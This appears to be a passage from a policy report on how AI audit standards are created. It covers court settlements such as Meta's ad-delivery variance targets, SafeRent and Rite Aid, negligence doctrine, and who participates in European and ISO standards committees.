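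Under the June version of SB 813, a commission would have published standards, set rules on conflicts of interest and written procedures for suspending bad auditors. TechNet opposed the bill, and the Chamber opposed it unless it was amended. After the commission was dropped, the Business Software Alliance argued that legislators should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before they build a system to govern the verifiers. Together, these arguments would keep the state from starting, because it could not require audits until standards existed and could not prepare for audits until it had decided to require them.

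No single organisation made the whole circular argument, though. The Business Software Alliance did not sign the 2025 letter. TechNet and the Chamber objected to California writing the standards, which is consistent with wanting standards from ISO instead. They also had a decent practical reason. Ohio was considering its own IVO scheme and Connecticut had a pilot programme, so a developer might have to satisfy conflicting tests in several states. The Alliance's point about order also has some merit, because it is hard to write a good test without knowing what it is for. However, the commission was to begin with uses that state law already regulates, where the purpose is fairly clear.

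Waiting for ISO is a weak alternative, however. Its standard for AI management took about 40 months and does not involve testing models, and California cannot order a better one or set a deadline. A finished standard probably would not satisfy every objector either. The Alliance's letter recommends impact assessments and risk management programmes, which companies usually carry out themselves, as ways to hold companies accountable "without creating the concerns caused by third-party audits". Missing standards are therefore only part of the Alliance's objection, and it might still oppose compulsory audits even if legislators spent years producing good standards.

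California's and Illinois's laws could partly complement each other. Illinois's audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for its IVO criteria. A developer that needs an Illinois auditor could later choose one that California has designated and cite the designation as evidence of the auditor's competence, though the developer would still be relying on a test that the auditor had proposed.

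## How do lawsuits and settlements create audit standards?

Under SB 813, a California court decides how much weight a company's audit deserves, but lawsuits can also create new audit standards. The parties to a settlement can write a test for one company and appoint someone to check the results. A company's critics can sometimes get it to accept an outside review without suing. When a court decides who must pay for an accident, it can find that a careful company would have had its system checked.

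### Meta's housing adverts

A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Meta's delivery algorithm chooses which of those people see the advert. Fair-housing groups challenged the targeting first. In a 2019 settlement, Meta agreed to remove targeting options for housing adverts that relate to race, sex and other legally protected characteristics, and to change a tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's customers. Researchers later found that the changed tool still produced biased audiences, as *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

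Restricting what advertisers could select had therefore not solved the problem of who saw the adverts. On 21 June 2022 the federal government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and, the same day, filed a settlement in which Meta denied wrongdoing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using the similar-audience tool for housing adverts. Meta also had to build a "Variance Reduction System", which adjusts an advert's delivery while it is running so that its actual audience better matches the people who could have seen it.

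The measure of success is called the variance. Each display of an advert to a user counts as one impression. Let $e_g$ be group $g$'s share of all the impressions, for any advert, that the eligible users received in the past 30 days, and let $d_g$ be its share of the impressions for this particular advert. The variance is

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

Suppose White users account for 50% of the eligible impressions, Black users for 20%, Hispanic users for 20% and everyone else for 10%. If the advert's own impressions split 58%, 14%, 18% and 10%, the variance is half of 8 + 6 + 2 + 0, or 8%. Meta would have to move 8% of the impressions between groups to get a perfect match. (Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.)

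The two sides settled before they had decided how low the variance should be. They gave themselves until 16 December 2022 to agree on targets, and Meta had to report on its development and testing every month. If they failed to agree, the settlement would lapse at the end of the year and both sides would return to their earlier legal positions. They needed a short extension, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent the judge the agreed figures on 9 January 2023. For adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, the targets rose in three steps. The last column gives the results from the reviewer's fifth report.

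| Share of adverts that must meet the limit | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | By December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

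A similar set of slightly lower targets covers all adverts with at least 300 impressions.

These are among the most specific criteria in any AI audit so far, and the parties wrote them in about six and a half months, compared with roughly 40 months for ISO/IEC 42001. They had a deadline, only two sides had to agree, and the test had to fit only one company's system. But tenants, landlords and other platforms had no chance to comment on a draft. The letter also doesn't explain the figures, though targets as specific as 84.5% look like estimates of what Meta's system could achieve rather than judgements about how much disparity is acceptable.

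### A reviewer with a judge behind it

An outside reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness had to verify Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the consultancy Guidehouse, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice, and the judge would have chosen if the two sides had disagreed. Neither side could propose a firm it had already consulted on the matter, and both had to disclose any other work the firm had done for them in the previous five years.

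The rules on access and failure were also stronger than those in most of the voluntary schemes. Meta had to supply whatever information was necessary to verify the targets, and a dispute over what was necessary could go to the judge. If Meta missed the targets, it had to explain why and describe its remedy. After two misses in a row, the parties could start a process that allowed the court to impose "any remedy authorized by law or equity", a power nobody has over the signatories of the White House accord. If Meta marked information as confidential, the reviewer could share it only with the government, which was the main limit on openness.

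Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta had beaten every target by at least 3.4 percentage points. Guidehouse's calculations all matched Meta's to a tenth of a point, but this is limited confirmation because Guidehouse did the same arithmetic on totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it built an artificial dataset to examine how Meta samples users, estimates race and adds random noise to protect privacy. The results were sensitive to some of the choices in these methods, such as how confident Meta must be before assigning someone to a racial group. Guidehouse considered the choices reasonable, and several were part of the parties' agreement.

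Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They bought pairs of identical adverts for things like golf and hair products, and labelled one advert in each pair as a housing advert to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs they analysed by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. This is good evidence that the system has a real effect, but it is not quite independent of the system, because the researchers could not see Meta's baseline. They estimated it by averaging the adverts on which the system was running, which tends to make those adverts look close to the target.

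### What the variance leaves out

In the example above, Black users received 30% fewer impressions than their eligible share, and White users received 16% more. Dividing 0.70 by 1.16 gives a ratio of 0.60, well below the four-fifths threshold used in hiring, yet the advert is well within the 10% variance limit. The variance limits allow larger relative disparities for small groups. If Black users account for 5% of the eligible impressions for an advert and none of them sees it, the variance can be just 5%, which meets even the stricter limit.

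Imana and colleagues identify three further gaps. First, the variance counts impressions, not people. If men and women made up equal shares of the eligible audience, an algorithm that showed an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would show no variance by sex.

They also point out that every advert above the minimum size counts equally, so Meta could in theory let the largest adverts miss the limits and still meet its targets with smaller ones. Using data on about 33,000 political adverts, they calculated that exempting the largest 19% would leave 78.9% of all impressions unprotected. They have no evidence that Meta did this, and Guidehouse could have checked, since it received the number of impressions for each advert.

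The third gap concerns cost. Meta can lower the variance by showing an advert to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to any more people in the other groups. In the paired experiments, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average when the system was on, and cost 12% more per person reached. For the hair-product advert, both groups saw less of it in four of six comparisons. The experiments were small, at $20 per advert, and used only North Carolina audiences. The researchers also tried an alternative based on splitting an advert's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less, but the agreed targets gave Meta no reason to look for it. An advertiser or a tenants' group that had seen a draft of the targets might well have asked who would pay to meet them.

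### The end of the term

The settlement's term was due to end on 27 June 2026. Meta had to run the system, meet the targets and pay a reviewer only during that term. The parties could extend the term only by jointly asking the court to amend the agreement. Without such an amendment, Meta has since been free to loosen the system or switch it off, provided it does not break the Fair Housing Act. As of January 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case listed five reviewer reports, the last covering the period to August 2024.

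By then the government had little interest in an extension. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. He also told them to re-examine existing court settlements based on disparate impact. A change of government can therefore weaken a settlement before it expires, because the agency that negotiated the test also decides how strictly to enforce it.

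### Two settlements with less exact tests

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women who held federally funded housing vouchers, sued the tenant-screening company SafeRent in Massachusetts in May 2022. SafeRent scores rental applicants from 200 to 800, and landlords use the scores to accept or reject them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, the score relied heavily on credit and eviction history but ignored vouchers, even though a public agency pays most of a voucher holder's rent. The judge rejected SafeRent's argument that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it in July 2023, and the parties settled in March 2024.

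SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million and denied wrongdoing. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), it must also stop supplying scores and accept-or-decline recommendations for voucher holders for five years, unless an outside organisation has validated the score for them. The agreement names the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights organisation, as the validator for SafeRent's own score, unless both sides agree on another. If a third party supplies the score, the applicants' lawyers must approve the validator, though they may not unreasonably refuse.

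This gives the people the tool rejected a say, through their lawyers, in who audits it. In New York City, the vendor or employer alone chooses the auditor. But the agreement doesn't define "valid", so one validator could test whether the score predicts missed rent as accurately for voucher holders as for other tenants, while another could test whether it rejects Black voucher holders more often than White ones. A score could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

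SafeRent can also avoid validation by sending landlords background information without a score. It may still pass on an ordinary credit score from another company, such as FICO, without validation, even though the case was partly about relying on credit history.

The *Final Approval Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts keeps the court in charge of enforcing the settlement for five years. Members of the affected classes could object before the judge approved the settlement, but none did. The chance to object still gave them more say than anyone outside the Meta talks had. However, the judge had to decide whether the settlement was fair to those class members, and nobody had to show that the validation clause would work as an audit.

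The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to identify suspected shoplifters, that the system misidentified customers, and that staff falsely accused some of them of theft. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years and made it delete the photographs and any algorithms derived from them. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, Rite Aid also had to set up a monitoring programme to identify and address risks before using any other automated biometric security system. The programme includes testing how often the system makes mistakes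 and whether they affect particular groups more. Rite Aid had to stop using the system if it could not control the risks, a condition that leaves far more to judgement than Meta's percentages do.

FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wanted industry to treat the order as "a baseline" for algorithmic fairness programmes, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023). Rite Aid was already bankrupt when it signed the order, and it closed its last shops in October 2025. The ban on facial recognition would have lasted until early 2029, so the company never tested a new system under the order.

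### Upstart and the fairer model

Upstart, an online lender, accepted an outside audit without a lawsuit. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart's model seemed to penalise borrowers who had attended historically Black universities. In one comparison, a hypothetical graduate of Howard University would have paid about $3,500 more for a $30,000 loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. That December, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

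The monitor followed the three steps from *Albemarle Paper v. Moody*, which end with a search for a less discriminatory alternative. A monitor with access to a lender's data can search for one much better than a rejected borrower, by training many versions of the model and comparing them.

The search led the monitor and Upstart to disagree about how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. The monitor essentially argued that any estimate of a model's accuracy is uncertain, so a fairer model whose accuracy falls within that range of uncertainty performs comparably, and the lender should be willing to adopt it. Upstart objected that even small losses of accuracy matter to a lender. The final report, in March 2024, recorded an impasse.

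An invented example shows why both positions are reasonable. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans of $10,000 each. It expects 5.0% of borrowers to default with its current model and 5.1% with a fairer one, but each estimate could be wrong by 0.2 percentage points either way. The monitor could say that the data do not show a real difference between the models. The lender could reply that its best estimate is still 100 extra defaults, which would cost it up to $1 million. Statistics cannot settle who should bear the cost of this uncertainty.

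Discrimination law doesn't settle the question precisely either. Courts have required that an alternative serve the employer or lender about as well, but they haven't defined "about". A judge could have decided the matter in Upstart's case, but the agreement was private, so the lender kept the final decision. The reports did make the disagreement public, so other lenders and regulators can learn from it. A confidential settlement would probably not have allowed that.

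### When an audit becomes the expected precaution

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast warnings of the storm, and other tugs on the route had heard them and taken shelter. The two tugs had no working radio receivers. The tugs' owners argued that they had followed custom, because most tug companies did not supply radios.

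In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for not having working radio receivers, even though other owners also did without them. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what care requires. The court technically found the tugs unseaworthy, but lawyers have since treated the case as a leading authority on negligence. By the same reasoning, an AI developer whose unaudited model caused an accident could not escape liability merely by showing that its competitors did not have their models audited either.

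Hand later put the underlying reasoning into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In a version suited to audits, let $B$ be the cost of the audit, $L$ the harm from an accident and $\Delta P$ the amount by which the audit lowers the accident's probability. Skipping the audit is negligent if

$$B < \Delta P \times L$$

Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage and an audit costs $2 million (these figures are also invented). If the audit would lower the probability of an accident from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent $5 million of expected damage, and a careful company would buy it. If it would lower the probability only to 0.9%, it would prevent $1 million, and the company could reasonably decline. The decision depends on how much the audit would lower the probability, and without an accepted standard a court has little basis for estimating that.

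An injured person also has to show that the audit would have made a difference. This was easy to show in the tug case, because the warnings had been broadcast and other crews had acted on them. A victim of an AI accident would need evidence that an auditor would probably have found the fault and that the company would have fixed it. An auditor who only read the company's policies might have missed it. Negligence law can push companies to get audits, but courts will rarely specify the audit method, and only after somebody has been harmed.

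Discrimination law creates similar pressure, and *Mobley v. Workday* could extend it from employers to vendors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in California in 2023. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its tools. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

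If courts uphold the agent theory, a vendor will have a strong reason to test its tool across all its customers, because it could be liable for rejections by any of them. It would also need to test more than New York City requires. Local Law 144 does not cover age, so excellent published ratios for race and sex would not help a vendor answer the main claim in *Mobley*, which is age discrimination.

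The same pressure can make audits less public. If a vendor tests for age bias and finds it, future plaintiffs could use the results as evidence. Companies therefore often have their lawyers commission the tests, hoping that legal privilege will keep the results out of court. During a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to give the plaintiffs and their experts data that no voluntary auditor would see, but a protective order may prevent them from publishing what they find.

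The question from *The T.J. Hooper* may soon arise for frontier AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI could point out that other developers had similar safeguards, but under Hand's reasoning that would not be a complete defence. Evidence about outside testing could matter in such a case even if no court orders an audit of OpenAI. A settlement could go further and specify the tests, as Meta's did.

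### Has anyone else adopted these tests?

The Justice Department called the Meta settlement "groundbreaking" and hoped that other platforms would follow, as Marketing Dive reported. There is no public evidence that any other platform, regulator or standards body has adopted the variance measure or its thresholds. The same is true of SafeRent's validation clause and the Rite Aid monitoring programme.

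A settlement binds only those who sign it and sets no precedent for other courts. The SafeRent order forbids anyone to use it as evidence that the company did something wrong. Meta's targets were made for its own ad delivery system and might be impossible, or far too easy, for a smaller platform to meet. A competitor has little reason to voluntarily adopt a test it didn't help write, especially one that raises its advertisers' costs.

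The closest the system came to wider adoption was when Meta voluntarily extended it to job and credit adverts. Imana and colleagues tested the extension with the hair-product advert, which tends to reach Black women. When they labelled it as a housing advert, 43 to 44% of the users who saw it were Black, close to the estimated baseline of 42%. When they labelled it as a job or credit advert, the share was 55 to 60%, not much below the 60 to 65% with the system off. The variance stayed above 10% for both job and credit adverts.

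Imana and colleagues tested only one advert this way, on three audiences, so the result may not hold for real job adverts. But the result fits Meta's incentives, because Meta had promised the court specific results for housing and had published no targets for jobs or credit. They recommend that Meta publish such targets. Without them, an outsider who measures a variance of 15% on a job advert cannot tell whether the system has failed or is working as Meta intended.

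## Who takes part in writing the standards, and does it change them?

Only two sides negotiated the test for Meta's housing adverts, so it is clear who had a say in it. Hundreds of people write the European AI standards through JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. The two organisations do not publish these people's names or employers, so outsiders have to work out for themselves who sits on the committee.

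### Two counts of one committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published the best-known count in *Bias baked in* (2025). Its researchers found 143 people, most by searching LinkedIn for mentions of JTC 21 and a few through other people's posts or conference profiles. The group's complaint later prompted the European Ombudsman's inquiry.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
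|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which seemed to have one representative each. Microsoft and IBM had four each.

Corporate Europe Observatory seems optimistic in seeing no reason to expect bias in its sample, since a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason than a civil servant to list a committee seat online. The sample is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the sample missed 57 of them, and companies and consultancies could have held anywhere from 39% to 68% of the seats, depending on who those 57 were. *The Annual AI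 Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, puts the number at over 300, which would widen the range further.

In that response, the Commission accepted that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. Thirteen months later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That figure came from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. The Commission gave no response rate, and the results are on an internal platform. People who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to answer.

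The two counts may not conflict. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample had called themselves independents, the companies' share would be 38%, a minority. So the dispute depends largely on whom the consultants work for, which they don't have to declare.

The figures for national committees are firmer because a few countries publish their membership lists. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reports that the campaigners found a corporate share of 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. Civil society had 4% of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones.

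There is no recent count of who takes part in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, so Corporate Europe Observatory relies on a 2004 study of ISO in general. In that study, industry and consultants made up half of the participants and NGOs 3%. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that a Huawei vice-president chairs SC 42. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the national bodies on SC 42 as generalists that mostly lack deep technical knowledge of AI. They therefore depend on whoever advises them, and companies can offer the most advisers.

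### What a seat costs

Someone whom the CV tool rejected could in principle help to write the European standard on bias. She would join her national standards body, usually for a fee, and ask for a place on its AI committee. She would have to read long, technical drafts and pay for her own travel and hotels. One participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. She might also struggle to find out whom to ask. *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), a European Commission survey of member states, found that eight of the 14 that answered had no contact point for small firms, societal groups or academics who wanted to take part.

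A multinational faces the same fees but hardly notices them. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) attributes most participation to large multinationals, which can keep teams of experienced experts and join in every country where they have an office. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries making very similar points, who turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled something similar on the record. These are anecdotes, mostly from critics, but the tactic would make sense in working groups that decide by consensus, where seven people making the same point can look like wide agreement.

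Membership lists probably understate the imbalance. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text.

The EU pays four organisations to represent groups that would otherwise be absent in standards work. According to the European Commission, the average yearly grants are €1.65 million for small firms (SBS), €1.37 million for consumers (ANEC), €833,000 for the environment (ECOS) and €366,000 for workers (ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation). The total of about €4.2 million a year has to cover standards for products as different as toys and AI.

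The funding has allowed some of these organisations to do more than attend meetings. SBS chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so it judges when that group has reached consensus. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. ECOS mostly just follows the AI work. In a reply attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC cite a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers as efforts beyond what is customary for other standards. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) also includes plans for indicators that working groups could use to measure their own inclusiveness. Publishing the results would settle some of the argument about numbers.

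The funding helps much less at the international level, where the four organisations have no automatic right to take part in ISO/IEC work. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that none of its contributors could attend the October 2025 SC 42 meeting in Sydney in person, so they worked from the meeting documents. This limited access also affects Europe, because JTC 21 lets ISO lead some projects, including a method for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

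### Consultation, votes and vetoes

The four funded organisations can comment, argue and even chair, but only national bodies can vote. According to *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (2025), CEN and CENELEC weight the votes by population, which makes the German bodies among the most powerful. A trade union or company therefore gains much more by persuading the German committee than by persuading the Maltese one.

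Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Delegation leaders must present the position their national committee agreed on, which limits their influence, but they have some room in how they present it. One participant said that a skilled leader can "abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object".

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, which is close to a veto, and nobody who represents job applicants or tenants has a comparable power.

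Whoever supplies the first draft of a standard has an advantage outside the formal voting rules. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, says drafting often begins with an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less they have to change.

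In October 2025 the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's technical work narrowed participation in drafting further. It let some drafts skip the final vote, and it asked JTC 21 to form small groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would see those six only for information and final comments. This arrangement favours organisations that could afford to be active in the first place. ETUC reports that some experts raised concerns, and that the committee's chair drew up a plan to take those concerns into account.

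### What would show that participation changed a text?

Taking part in writing a standard is weak evidence of having influenced it. Showing influence convincingly requires the text from before and after a change, a record that somebody asked for the change between the two versions, and some reason to think it would not have happened anyway. Few of the cases so far have all three.

| Change | Before and after | Recorded request | Could something else explain it? |
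|---|---|---|---|
| New York City bars in-house auditors | Public | Yes, in published letters | Unlikely, because the rule repeats a phrase from one letter |
| SB 813 lets the Legislature appoint two commissioners | Public | Yes, from Encode | Unlikely, because a committee recorded the link |
| The EU code narrows the duty to use outside evaluators | Public | Yes, but in both directions | Yes |
| The EU writes its own quality standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001 | Public | Only in interviews | Yes |
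| Federal framework for testing models | Confidential | Unknown | Unknown |

In the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the side with more people seems to have lost. An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use 42001 as the European standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited 42001 and also edited the European project. In the end, the experts agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the AI Act required.

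The Commission had ruled 42001 unsuitable, and a standard that the Commission will not cite is of little use to anyone, including Microsoft. The same expert said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged ISO's definition of risk until JTC 21 had to fit it to a law. Many experts sit on both committees, so the law and the Commission's veto explain the change at least as well as the presence of independent experts in the working group does. The independent experts may still have helped by showing the Commission what was wrong.

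The same test should apply to the campaigners' claims of corporate influence. The expert also said that ISO/IEC standards often remain recommendations because technology companies lobby against requirements. That may be true, but *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* notes that ISO/IEC guidelines prohibit addressing legal compliance, to avoid creating barriers to trade. Standards meant for dozens of legal systems might well be weak even without lobbying.

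Researchers have found stronger evidence outside AI. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee compared nearly 1,700 public comments on more than 30 US federal rules with the changes that agencies made between draft and final text. Business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not, and the influence grew as businesses' share of the comments rose. The study meets the first two conditions well, but the third is harder to meet because business comments may have contained more usable detail.

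Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack came closer to meeting the third in *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), a study of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. For a while, the emails announcing new proposals replaced some authors' names with "et al." when there were unusually many submissions. Whether readers saw a famous name therefore depended on the number of submissions, which has little to do with the quality of a proposal. Visible names explained up to three quarters of the gap in publication between well-known and lesser-known authors. The effect disappeared for proposals that had already passed a first screening and received closer scrutiny.

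If AI committees work the same way, who proposes a text matters most when few people have time to read it. When five people write and twenty follow along, a proposer's familiar name or employer could have a lot of influence. Adding members might reduce that influence if they read the drafts carefully, but otherwise it wouldn't help much.

Outsiders cannot repeat such a study on JTC 21 while the minutes and affiliations are secret. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups. The Commission answered that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that the same rule would exclude AI companies and their expertise. This is a good argument against banning people with conflicts, but naming their employers would exclude nobody. The Commission also said that publishing who takes part, or what they write,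 could affect the standards bodies' business model. That is plausible for drafts, which the bodies hope to sell as finished standards, but much less plausible for a list of employers. The internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so even the Commission cannot look up who employs them.

The Ombudsman took the matter seriously but did not order anything. In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she pointed out that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest in reading finished standards extends to minutes and lists of participants. In her November decision, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully and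 is working to involve civil society more. She still urged more openness.

### A standing board for audit standards

To change who writes audit standards, Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board, a permanent and independent body that would develop auditing methods and keep revising them. Companies, auditors, regulators, ethicists and the public would take part, including people harmed by AI systems. Working groups would handle particular uses, such as medicine or policing. The board would mostly set principles, with some minimum rules and guidance for new cases. Governments would still decide what AI companies may do.

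The paper draws a different lesson from each of several industries. Aviation and nuclear regulators examine a company's safety culture as well as its equipment, so an AI auditor would survey staff about risks and check whether they can report problems. Financial auditors see confidential records without publishing them, so secrecy need not prevent access. The US accounting standards board answers new questions as they arise. The lesson from medicines is to hold regular inspections and publish the results.

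Critics object to industry-led standards because a company that sets its own test can pass it without being safe. They suspect that the industry's voluntary "maturity models" are attempts to pre-empt regulation, and they worry that the Frontier Model Forum could leave companies in control of the standards. They would require auditors to report a failure even if the company fixed it during the audit, because a patch does not show that the process that produced the fault has improved.

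They oppose fixed rules, including those in statutes, because AI changes too fast. Within a year, ChatGPT gained new underlying models and the ability to handle images, and outside programmers turned language models that only produced text into agents that pursue multi-step plans. Companies also have an incentive to get as close as they can to a numerical limit, and a published test can leak into the training data. They therefore prefer an independent board to direct government regulation, which they expect to be slower.

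An obvious worry is that the industry will capture the board, which needs its cooperation and knowledge. The authors concede that a board would not prevent this by itself, but reply that open work would at least make capture visible. The history of US financial auditing supports the worry. KPMG hired people from the audit oversight board, and some of its staff used confidential lists of the audits that board planned to inspect. Regulators did catch this, which may be the most anyone can expect of such a system. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and other misconduct.

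The paper calls on companies, auditors and regulators to push for a board, but it also leaves unclear who would fund it and who would appoint and dismiss its members. These choices would affect the board's independence. The SEC appoints the US audit oversight board and removed its chairman in 2021, so that board is only as independent as the SEC allows. If companies appointed the AI board, it would resemble the industry bodies that the paper criticises. One workable answer is to split the appointments between the governor and the Legislature, as California's short-lived plan for a commission in SB 813 did.

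A permanent board might not be fast, either. The US accounting standards board took about 19 months, from May 2022 to December 2023, to write one standard on how companies should value crypto-assets, which many companies had already held for years. The authors rely on guidance on single cases, which can come much sooner. But frequent changes to guidance cause the problem AIUC-1 already has, that two audits from different months may not be comparable. A board still looks better than a series of one-off committees, mainly because somebody would be responsible for correcting a test that proved wrong.

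### More accepted, more accurate or only slower?

Wider participation can make a standard more accurate when newcomers know something the drafters don't. TruEra's letter about New York City's average-score test is one example. People affected by a system have a different kind of knowledge. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed scheme could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than people. A deaf applicant would probably notice sooner than an engineer that a test of video interviews omits sign language. She would be less help in choosing a significance test, so it makes sense to involve affected people most in deciding what an audit covers and what counts as a failure.

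There is less evidence on acceptance, and it is not very encouraging. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. According to the Commission, JTC 21 has since brought in more civil-society experts than other product-safety committees have. Yet Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, which has a funded seat and leads the inclusiveness work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that decisions about fundamental rights do not belong with private organisations. Including more groups doesn't answer that objection, because it is to private organisations making these decisions at all. Taking part might even weaken a group's position, since the standards body can cite the group's presence as proof that the process was fair.

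Commercial conflict seems to delay standards more than public participation does. According to the campaigners, the argument over 42001 held up the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) similarly links a slowdown at the Internet Engineering Task Force between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts that arose as the internet became commercial. JTC 21 has also been short of people, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) records the committee's leaders calling new experts "essential" to finishing on time. Newcomers could speed up the work by helping with drafting, though those who only comment add to it.

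Public comment on the quality management standard was the only stage at which someone outside the committees could read the draft and object. The enquiry lasted twelve weeks, and the drafters then had to deal with the responses, but dropping it would have saved at most a few months out of about 41.

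## What separates a voluntary standard from an imposed one, and does it change behaviour?

EN 18286, the European standard that went through that enquiry, is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must prove its compliance with the AI Act in some other way. Many AI audit standards have this mixed status, so whether a standard is legally voluntary is a poor guide to how much it constrains a company. It is more useful to ask who can refuse the standard, who can revise it, who sees the audit result, what happens to a company that fails and who checks the auditor.

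| | AIUC-1 (voluntary) | White House accord (voluntary) | New York City's hiring law (imposed) | Illinois's frontier AI law (imposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse? | Any vendor | Any developer | Employers whose tools fall outside the definition | Developers below the size thresholds |
| Who can revise? | AIUC, every quarter | The signatories | The city | The legislature, though each developer can rewrite its own framework |
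| Who sees the result? | Buyers can look up the certificate | The company's board | Everyone, in summary | Everyone, in redacted form |
| What does failure cost? | The certificate, and perhaps insurance cover | No legal penalty | Nothing for a bad ratio, up to $1,500 a day for having no audit | Up to $3 million for breaking the framework |
| Who checks the auditor? | AIUC | No designated body | No designated body | No designated body |

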